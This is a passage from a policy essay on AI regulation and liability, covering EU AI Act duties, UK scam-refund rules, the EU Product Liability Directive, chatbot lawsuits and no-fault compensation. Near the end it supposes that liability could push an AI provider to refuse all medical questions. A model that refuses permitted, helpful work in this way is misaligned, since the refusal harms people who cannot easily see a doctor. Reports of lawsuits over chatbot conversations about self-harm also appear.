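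Article 14 doesn't mention explanations, forced pauses or the order of advice. This flexibility is sensible because the experiments' results conflict so much, but a provider could add a display that makes people trust the AI more and present it as support for oversight.

Article 50's transparency rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

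The marking rule may be more useful than the labels, because it doesn't depend on the reader. A social network's software could find the mark and slow the spread of a fake video before anyone watches it. The Act doesn't require networks to do this, though, and a criminal can use a tool that adds no mark.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties start as follows:

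| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Article 50, transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), marking by generators already on the market before August | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 14 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 14 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

For now, then, the design duties in force mostly concern telling people about AI or marking what it makes.

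### Where design goes wrong

Design measures take away some choices and make others harder. A 16-year-old with a night job can't opt out of a driving curfew, while an employee has to fill in a form to leave a pension scheme. With AI, these measures usually take up people's time. A 30-second pause before each of 200 summaries would take 100 minutes of a clerk's day, so an employer would do better to reserve pauses for summaries that could do serious damage.

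A default also suits some people badly. At Madrian and Shea's company, the default contribution was 3 per cent of pay, and some people who would probably have chosen to save more stayed at that rate. Others can't afford to save at all. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) studied automatic enrolment among small British employers and found that each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension and £7 to their overdrafts and other unsecured debt. Loan defaults fell slightly, so the extra debt doesn't seem to have ruined many people, but it offset about a fifth of the new saving.

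People get round measures that annoy them. Viscusi (1984) argued that safety caps made some parents feel safe enough to leave medicines within reach, and that others left the bottles open because the caps were hard to use. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 43 clinicians who were supposed to answer first didn't always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answer. None of the clinicians who saw the AI first broke the rules. This was a one-hour study with volunteers, and such lapses would probably be more common on a busy ward. Staff who find the office tool too slow can also open a public chatbot on their phones, where the employer's safeguards don't apply.

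Small experiments can mislead regulators about which designs work. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published trials of nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters, with all the trials run by two large American nudge units. On average, the nudges raised the targeted behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and by 1.4 in the units' trials. Much of the gap arose because journals favour striking results. The AI experiments are mostly small and recent, so later trials may also find smaller effects.

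It may be better to require a test of AI displays than a particular design. A government can set a safe temperature for bath water because skin burns in much the same way everywhere. No such number exists for AI displays, and a rule that suits this year's model may not suit the next. Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers to test high-risk systems to choose the right safeguards. Regulators could ask them to include ordinary users in those tests and to report both over-reliance and under-reliance.

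## Can liability do what literacy duties cannot?

Liability rules decide who pays after a harm, so they can give a company a reason to make its product safer even if users learn nothing. The best recent test comes from Britain, where banks have had to refund most victims of transfer scams since October 2024. An official evaluation found that losses fell by about a fifth, though some of the fraud probably moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Liability for AI is much less settled. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, and the EU's new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

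### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that person or company a reason to prevent accidents.

Suppose 50,000 clerks use an AI tool that summarises letters, and its mistakes cause 100 harms a year, each costing €10,000. The provider could make the tool show the sentence in the letter that each claim is based on. Alternatively, each clerk could take a one-hour course costing €40. If the course worked as well as the phishing lessons in San Diego, it would prevent one harm in eight.

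| | Provider's fix | Training every clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €300,000, once | €2 million |
| Harms prevented in a year | 60 | 12.5 |
| Losses avoided in a year | €600,000 | €125,000 |

If the clerks' employers bear the losses, they lose €20 per clerk each year. A €40 course would save them €2.50 per clerk a year, so it isn't worth buying. The employers can't redesign the tool, and the provider, which can, has little reason to spend €300,000 preventing other people's losses. If the provider has to pay for the harm instead, it recovers the cost of the redesign in six months.

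In theory, the employers could jointly pay for the fix at €6 per clerk. But thousands of firms would have to learn about the problem and agree to split the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Sometimes the user can prevent harm more easily than the provider can. A lawyer, for example, can look up a citation in a minute and knows which citations matter to the case. In other situations both sides need to take care, which is why courts often reduce a victim's compensation if the victim was careless too.

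### What a victim has to prove

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The provider in the example would be negligent without the fix, because the fix costs €300,000 and would prevent €600,000 of expected harm. With the fix, it has taken reasonable care, and the victims of the other 40 harms get no compensation.

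Strict liability applies even when the provider wasn't careless. Under its purest form, the provider would pay for those 40 harms as well, so it would keep looking for cheap precautions that no court had thought of. Product liability law usually also requires that the product was defective. The defect can be an unsafe design or a failure to warn users about a risk.

The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product law calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. A warning doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have made the product safer. The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle the same year in the case of Roberto Martinez, a mechanic who had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown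 into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him, but he won because competitors were already selling tyres with a safer design.

A line under a chat window saying AI can make mistakes is a much weaker warning than that label. Where courts follow the principle, neither the line nor a training course would excuse a provider that left out a reasonable safeguard.

### Britain's refunds for scam victims

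In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks people into sending money themselves, for example by posing as their bank or selling a car that doesn't exist. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five working days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so for the first time every bank has a strong reason to close criminals' accounts.

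Firms can deduct up to £100. They can also refuse claims from customers who didn't take enough care, for instance by ignoring a warning, unless a vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. The rules don't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes with a seller.

The payments regulator, the PSR, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers the first year. It estimates that losses were 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023.

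| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

The rules reached every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and instead compared how much different firms improved. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total transfers cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by 23 per cent at most. Unusually bad results often improve without any help, as clicking did in the Florida phishing trial, but the worst firms had rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, a gap too large to put down to bad luck. Firms also said in interviews that the rules had led them to add or speed up measures such as payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

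The scheme's net benefit is less certain. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. But personal losses to scams involving payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused that whole increase, and if scams that take longer to report fell as much as the others, the net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is larger because fraud would otherwise have grown, partly through AI, which is plausible but impossible to measure.

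The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), objected that its figures show this type of fraud rising by 19 per cent in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams can take a year and a half to report them, so many of the 2025 claims were about scams from before the rules. But the 21 per cent estimate covers only scams that victims reported within six months, so it leaves out many of the slowest and most expensive ones.

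Newer figures support the banks' side. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that push payment losses rose another 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and cases rose 25 per cent. Slow reporting probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams, which people tend to notice when nothing arrives. But the figures include payments outside the scheme. The rules may well have limited losses, but they haven't stopped fraud from growing.

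### Do refunds make customers careless?

People who expect a refund may take less care, a problem that economists call moral hazard. So far there is little sign of it. Over the first 18 months, firms rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, according to the regulator's data page (PSR, 2026), and the share had fallen to 2 per cent by early 2026. Firms refunded 88 per cent of eligible losses. (The 65 per cent in the table is lower because it includes losses that the scheme doesn't cover.)

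Rejected claims are a poor measure of carelessness, though. Banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to apply even when they think a customer fell short of it. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases on this ground, while others never used it. A January 2025 survey provides better evidence. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. The objection could become stronger as awareness spreads, so the question needs another look in a few years.

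American law has limited what customers lose to card fraud since the 1970s. A cardholder owes at most $50 if a thief uses their credit card. For debit cards, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it, and generally $500 after that. Customers who don't report fraud on a bank statement within 60 days can lose everything taken after that. The customer is therefore still responsible for the easiest precaution, calling the bank, and the bank is responsible for the rest.

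British banks once found it easier than American banks did to blame customers for disputed cash withdrawals. Anderson and Moore (2006) write in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. They attribute this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew nobody would take complaints seriously. This comparison of two countries is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that moral hazard affects companies as well as customers.

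The American limits cover only payments that someone else makes without permission. A parent who is tricked by a cloned voice into paying a ransom has authorised the payment and usually has no right to a refund. In Britain the same parent would probably get a refund if the money went to another British account, whether or not anybody had taught them about voice cloning.

British banks may not be able to prevent fraud at the lowest cost either. In the first half of 2026, 58 per cent of push payment cases started on online platforms, which pay none of the refunds. A social network can protect thousands of people by removing one fake advertisement, whereas a bank has to stop each payment separately. UK Finance wants platforms and telecoms companies to do more and contribute money. It has an interest in sharing the bill, but the argument is sound. The regulator planned to consult on changes in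 December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### The EU's new rules for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. It doesn't cover property or data that people use only for work. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which is similar to the American principle.

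The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. A product that breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered counts as defective unless the company proves otherwise. Once the AI Act's design duties for high-risk systems begin, a provider that ignored them could therefore face lawsuits as well as fines.

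Many AI harms remain outside the directive. It does not cover the time that the Tasmanian studio lost to a bank's misdirected calls, or the opportunity that a job applicant loses when an AI tool unfairly rejects them. It also exempts free open-source software developed outside a business.

Liability for a chatbot's advice is less clear, because according to the preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case under the old directive in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the tip had a toxic reaction, but the court ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a wrong dose of medicine, and a claimant could reply that the software that produced the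 dose is the defective product. No EU-level ruling has settled this yet.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses out may have to sue the government. The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market, though substantially modifying an AI system later can bring it under the new ones.

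The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a provider or deployer had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless deployer, such as a hospital or an insurer, therefore depend mostly on national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

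### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its chatbots' messages. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, emphasises that the judge also refused to dismiss the company's founders from the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

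The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents say that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, this is strong evidence that a safer design was available, because the company had already built the necessary tool.

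Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports OpenAI's reply that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused what happened. This defence puts responsibility back on the user, as Willis feared financial education would. It is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, since designers are supposed to plan for foreseeable misuse.

The Raine case is now grouped with similar suits before one San Francisco court. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits in the group as of February 2026. In five of them, the people who died were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so protections for children alone would not have covered them all.

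*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private claims that the lawyers expected to join the San Francisco group. Eight state attorneys general also sued on the same day in October. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a suit by Texas. The eight states mainly argue that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. This route may be easier than product liability, because a state can try to prove that a statement was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

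In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that product law doesn't apply because ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The judge in Garcia's case rejected a similar argument at an early stage, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### Lawyers who knew better

Courts have been penalising lawyers for invented citations since at least 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Lawyers are a good test of whether penalties work on informed users because they have a professional duty to check citations, checking takes little effort, and opponents have a strong reason to expose invented ones.

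The number of cases is still rising. The database that Mukunda cited had passed 1,300 entries, after gaining an average of more than three a day over a year. The increase may mean that penalties are failing to deter people, but it could also reflect wider use of AI or courts getting better at spotting AI fabrications. Many entries also come from people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of the penalties.

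Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in the first year. Two per cent contain an invented case and judges notice half of those, so the database gains 100 entries. The next year lawyers file 200,000 such briefs, 0.5 per cent contain an invented case, and judges notice 90 per cent of those. The database gains 900 entries, nine times as many as the year before, although the error rate has fallen by three-quarters.

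Researchers could test whether penalties deter lawyers by checking random samples of briefs from courts that introduced heavy penalties and from similar courts that didn't, before and after the change. Nagin (2013) concludes in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* that, for crime in general, the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If that holds for lawyers, software that checks every filing would deter them more than larger fines for the few who get caught.

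A penalty, like a course, can also fail because a tired lawyer who thinks the brief is finished isn't weighing risks. Firms can respond better, since they can buy checking software or have a second person look up each case. Penalties on firms therefore seem more promising than penalties on individuals, though nobody has compared the two.

### Training records in court

Training records can help or hurt an employer in a lawsuit. Suppose an insurer's clerk approves an AI summary that leaves out a policyholder's illness, and the policyholder loses money. In many countries an employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work however well it trained them, so the training record is no defence to that claim. The record is more useful if the policyholder claims the insurer itself was careless, for example by letting untrained people use the tool.

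The same course can then become evidence against the insurer. If the insurer used a slide to warn staff that the tool leaves out a diagnosis in one letter out of fifty, it can hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable. The policyholder's lawyer will ask why it relied on that warning instead of a second check. A lawyer would ask the same about Sullivan & Cromwell's modules, which contain repeated warnings about invented cases. American federal courts don't let a claimant use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so a company can safely start a course afterwards, but the rule doesn't protect material from before the accident.

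This could tempt employers to keep their courses vague, because a slide about AI's general limitations is less damaging in court than an error rate. Judges could remove that temptation by treating an employer that never looked for errors as at least as careless as one that found some and told its staff.

Judges may also give training records too much weight. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied more than 1,000 American rulings on employment discrimination. They found that judges increasingly accepted policies and complaint procedures as a sign of fair treatment, without asking whether those measures worked. If courts treat AI courses the same way, a completion record could protect an employer whose staff still miss most errors.

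### Where liability falls short

Proving the cause is often the hardest part of a liability claim. Suppose doctors normally miss 10 cancers in every 100, and a faulty AI tool raises this to 14. The tool has caused four missed cancers, but nobody can tell which four. Each of the 14 patients can show only a 29 per cent chance that the tool was responsible. Courts usually require more than 50 per cent, so all 14 lose and the provider pays nothing. If the tool had raised the number to 25, the chance would be 60 per cent and all 25 might win, including the 10 whose cancers the doctors would have missed anyway.

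Causes are even harder to establish in human lives. One suit against OpenAI concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg killing his mother, and another concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause the suicide case while a state court hears the other, so two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

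Small losses rarely reach court. If an AI billing tool overcharges 50,000 people by €5 each, the total is €250,000, but no customer will hire a lawyer to recover €5. Group lawsuits help in countries that allow them, as long as people notice the loss.

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) called this *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A start-up with €100,000 that might cause €5 million of harm has only €100,000 to lose, so it takes too little care. Lawmakers can require insurance, which at least gives an insurer a reason to check the product. Neither liability nor mandatory insurance reaches anonymous scammers.

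Lawsuits are also slow. Nearly two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement. By the time a court rules on a chatbot's design, the company may have replaced the model several times.

Finally, liability can make companies too cautious. Kessler and McClellan (1996) found that when American states limited lawsuits against doctors, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial rise in deaths or complications. Some of the earlier care had apparently protected doctors from lawsuits without helping patients. An AI provider could likewise refuse all medical questions, because it would pay for each harmful answer but earn little extra from each helpful one. This would harm people who can't easily see a doctor, and they couldn't sue over the refusal.

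### Compensation without proof of fault

No-fault schemes compensate injured people whether or not anyone was to blame. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that AI strengthens the case for these schemes. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital tells her to use an AI tool that is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The tool gives a 76 per cent chance of one condition and she treats the patient for it, but the patient has a different condition, for which the treatment is dangerous. A court may find her negligent if a specialist would have got it right, although she did what a conscientious person would do in her position. The patient has to choose between suing the hospital and suing the developer, and may be unable to find out how the tool reached its answer.

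New Zealand's accident scheme, which began in 1974, covers injuries from medical treatment unless they are a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of that treatment. Staff at the scheme gather the evidence, so a claim doesn't depend on what the patient knows. The patient gets a written decision but gives up the right to sue for damages.

Holm and colleagues acknowledge that such schemes usually cost more, because more people qualify, and that they may weaken the incentive to be careful. Evidence from American car insurance conflicts on whether they weaken that incentive. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimated that state no-fault laws limiting lawsuits raised road deaths by about 10 per cent, while Loughran (2001) found no effect on accidents.

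New Zealand pays for treatment injuries through a levy on earners and general taxation, so the maker of a bad diagnostic tool would contribute no more than anyone else. A scheme for AI could instead charge each provider according to the harm its product causes. The United States has a simpler charge for vaccines, a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. The tax pays into a compensation fund that Congress set up in 1986, after lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market.

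Charging providers by results would also avoid the problem of the 14 missed cancers. The fund could compensate all 14 patients and bill the provider for four of them, without anyone having to identify which four. The fund would need reliable figures on how many cancers doctors miss with and without the tool, and hospitals would have to start collecting those figures before they switched the tool on.
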